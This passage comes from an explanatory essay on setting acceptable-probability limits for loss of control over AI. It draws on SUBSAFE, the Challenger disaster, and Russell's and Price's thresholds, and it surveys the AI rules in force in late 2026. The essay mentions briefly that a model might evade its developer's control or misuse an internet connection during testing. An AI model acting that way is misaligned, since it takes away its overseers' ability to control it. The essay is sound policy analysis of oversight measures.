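Fixed requirements protect people when a probability estimate is wrong, but they can miss dangerous combinations of failures that estimating probabilities can reveal. The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared combine the two methods in very different proportions. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but regulators also test whether a bank would survive a specified recession, however unlikely the bank thinks that recession is.

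At the other extreme, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide evidence from observation, measurement or testing that the hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. They do use probabilities for hazards with no record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, but only to help improve the design. Loss of control over AI also has no record, so by the same principle an estimate of its probability could guide research and design but could not certify a system as safe.

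Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine probabilities with fixed requirements. In one possible arrangement, developers would model a system's risks, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, they argue that the probability must be zero and that regulators should demand proof. A proof could rule out many kinds of failure, but it could not guarantee a probability of zero, because it would cover only what had been specified, and the specification might be wrong.

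Such proofs are a long way off, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. But regulators could set simpler requirements now, such as making companies physically disconnect certain test environments from the internet. They would not first need to estimate how likely a model is to misuse a connection.

### Proposed limits for AI

Tegmark wants companies to calculate the risk of losing control before they build a superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has suggested a limit for that risk. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he took the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be 1 in 10 million a year. He argued that the acceptable chance of extinction should be lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, because extinction is worse. Shortform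 (2025), summarising a podcast with Russell, gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million a year.

Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's objective of 1 in 10,000. Starting from that objective and keeping his ratios would give a limit for extinction of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. Russell also concluded that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", which would be right if the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. But the same article quotes heads of AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Compared directly with Russell's limits, these figures are 10 million to 250 million times too high. His main point does not depend on the exact factor, since a risk of several per cent would exceed any of these limits.

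Others have made the comparison without proposing a number. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Russell has accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. This would be better than a single limit, because a system that might cause a billion dollars of damage and one that might end humanity should not have to meet the same standard.

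The size of the possible loss matters because even a tiny probability of killing everyone means many expected deaths. The limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton, three in a million, sounds strict. Applied to the 8 billion people alive today, it gives:

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 24,000 expected deaths

This counts only people now alive. If extinction also prevented the births of 100 billion people, the expected loss would rise by 300,000 lives, though philosophers disagree about whether to count people who would never exist.

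The same arithmetic can also support taking a risk. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, 600,000 people would die in each year of delay whom it could have saved. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would save lives overall only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. A delay would be worthwhile if the risk were several per cent and a year's work could reduce it noticeably. But a limit as low as Russell's needs further justification, such as the value of future generations, or the principle that nobody may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

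### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier, and the night before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected.

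NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39 per cent if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about 1 in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

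For AI that threatened the whole species, Price proposed commercial aviation as a very rough upper bound on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight. The proposed limits imply very different numbers of expected deaths among people now alive:

| Limit on the risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 3 in a million (Buck's account of Compton) | 24,000 |
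| 1 in 10 million (Price) | 800 |
| 1 in 100 million a year (Russell's higher limit) | 80 a year |
| 1 in a billion a year (Russell's lower limit) | 8 a year |

None of these numbers follows from a theory of how much risk is acceptable. Price and Russell took theirs from industries in which an accident leaves most of humanity alive, then treated extinction as worse. Price also does not specify what in AI development would correspond to a flight. A limit applied to each new model would allow a much higher total risk than the same limit applied to all AI development combined.

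Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, because someone could describe a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seemed to justify stopping a project. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises an enormous reward for handing over one's wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern to separate serious warnings from silly ones. He says the objection does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

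This is a good reply to someone who accepts those probabilities. A critic such as Narayanan or Kapoor, who thinks the estimates have no sound basis, can answer that a high estimate is still a guess. Price would say that decision-makers often have only rough expert judgements, and that NASA had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. He also puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. Hospitals treat suspected heart attacks in many people who turn out to be well, because missing a real one is much worse. By the same reasoning, someone who dismisses the risk from AI must be extremely confident of being right, even after allowing for their own possible errors.

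The argument is strongest as a case for taking the risk seriously. A hospital will examine a patient on little evidence of illness, but surgeons require much more before they operate. Similarly, a small probability of extinction may be enough to justify research and testing, but a ban on superintelligence would need a further argument about its downsides and whether it would work.

### What a required number might do

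The shuttle also illustrates a danger of numerical limits. If NASA had been required to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 before each launch, its managers already had a figure that met the requirement. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that brought its estimate below a limit. It could do this without lying, by treating several safeguards as independent when nobody could show otherwise.

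Johnson describes the same problem in reviews of particle colliders, where the people who know enough to assess an experiment usually have a connection to it. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who had worked on one safety review, said in 2010 that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", though he thought the public had a right to see the safety arguments demonstrated. Expert reviewers can also miss ordinary errors. In 2007 a magnet unit for CERN's collider exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and nobody had caught the error in four engineering reviews. Johnson adds that a safety calculation may require knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide. For example, CERN had relied on black-hole evaporation, which the collider itself might have confirmed. He thinks courts should examine such risks by qualitative reasoning instead of deferring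 to a calculated probability.

An independent auditor could catch some favourable assumptions but could not supply missing evidence. Even an honest company could hardly meet Russell's limit. With the error rates tried earlier on Buck's figure, the chance that the safety argument is unsound would alone add a risk of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's higher limit. For now, a limit this low would therefore amount to a ban, unless regulators accepted calculations that left out the chance of error. Those who want a ban could also ask for one directly, as some do, and avoid the risk that a regulator accepts a bad calculation.

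A limit might also permit something that governments should refuse outright. Once an official limit exists, a company whose estimate falls below it can claim to have earned permission, even if its critics object to building superintelligence on other grounds. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Johnson cites a 1946 American judgment about a coal mine that threatened to undermine a railway, in which the court held that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this principle would also rule out most railways, since every train journey has some risk. But a government can reduce the problem with limits by making a low estimate necessary but not sufficient for permission, much as aircraft must meet fixed requirements as well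 as a probability limit.

### Measures that need no agreed estimate

Some precautions are worth taking across nearly the whole range of serious estimates. Suppose that losing control would cost 1 trillion dollars, and compare two invented measures. One costs 10 million dollars and removes 1 per cent of the risk. The other costs 10 billion and removes half of it. The probabilities at which they break even, worked out as before, are:

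10 million ÷ (0.01 × 1 trillion) = 0.1 per cent

10 billion ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 2 per cent

Someone who puts the risk at 0.4 per cent and someone who puts it at 3 per cent should both support the cheaper measure. They would disagree only about the more expensive one.

Government testing is probably an example of the first kind, especially since it can also find dangers unrelated to loss of control. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials did not need to settle the probability of extinction before signing the agreements. Incident reporting and better isolation of test environments have similar advantages and would provide evidence for later estimates.

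This approach works less well when either choice could lead to large losses. Testing and reporting may be far too little if the risk is 10 per cent, while a long halt in AI development could be a great waste if the risk is 1 in a million. Governments that adopt only the measures everyone supports will still have to decide whether companies may build a superintelligence. If they delay while companies keep working towards one, they are in effect allowing it.

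### What the rules required in late 2026

None of the main rules on advanced AI in Europe and the United States requires a developer to state a numerical probability of losing control. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to model the most serious risks, including loss of control, and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But they may express the estimate in words or as a score instead of a probability. They must also set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with tiers based on what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on what they are.

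A company can comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without estimating the probability that people will lose control of AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical threshold for their likelihood. The incidents it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

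Companies also publish their own frameworks, which usually set limits on capabilities. A typical one requires stronger safeguards once a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues find such phrases useful for identifying a danger but too vague to enforce consistently. Even a precise capability limit would not be a limit on risk, because risk also depends on other factors.

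The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, focuses on checking safeguards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

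According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors will assess whether the controls work, which does not require an estimate of the probability of losing control. The companies have not set a deadline for finishing the audits.
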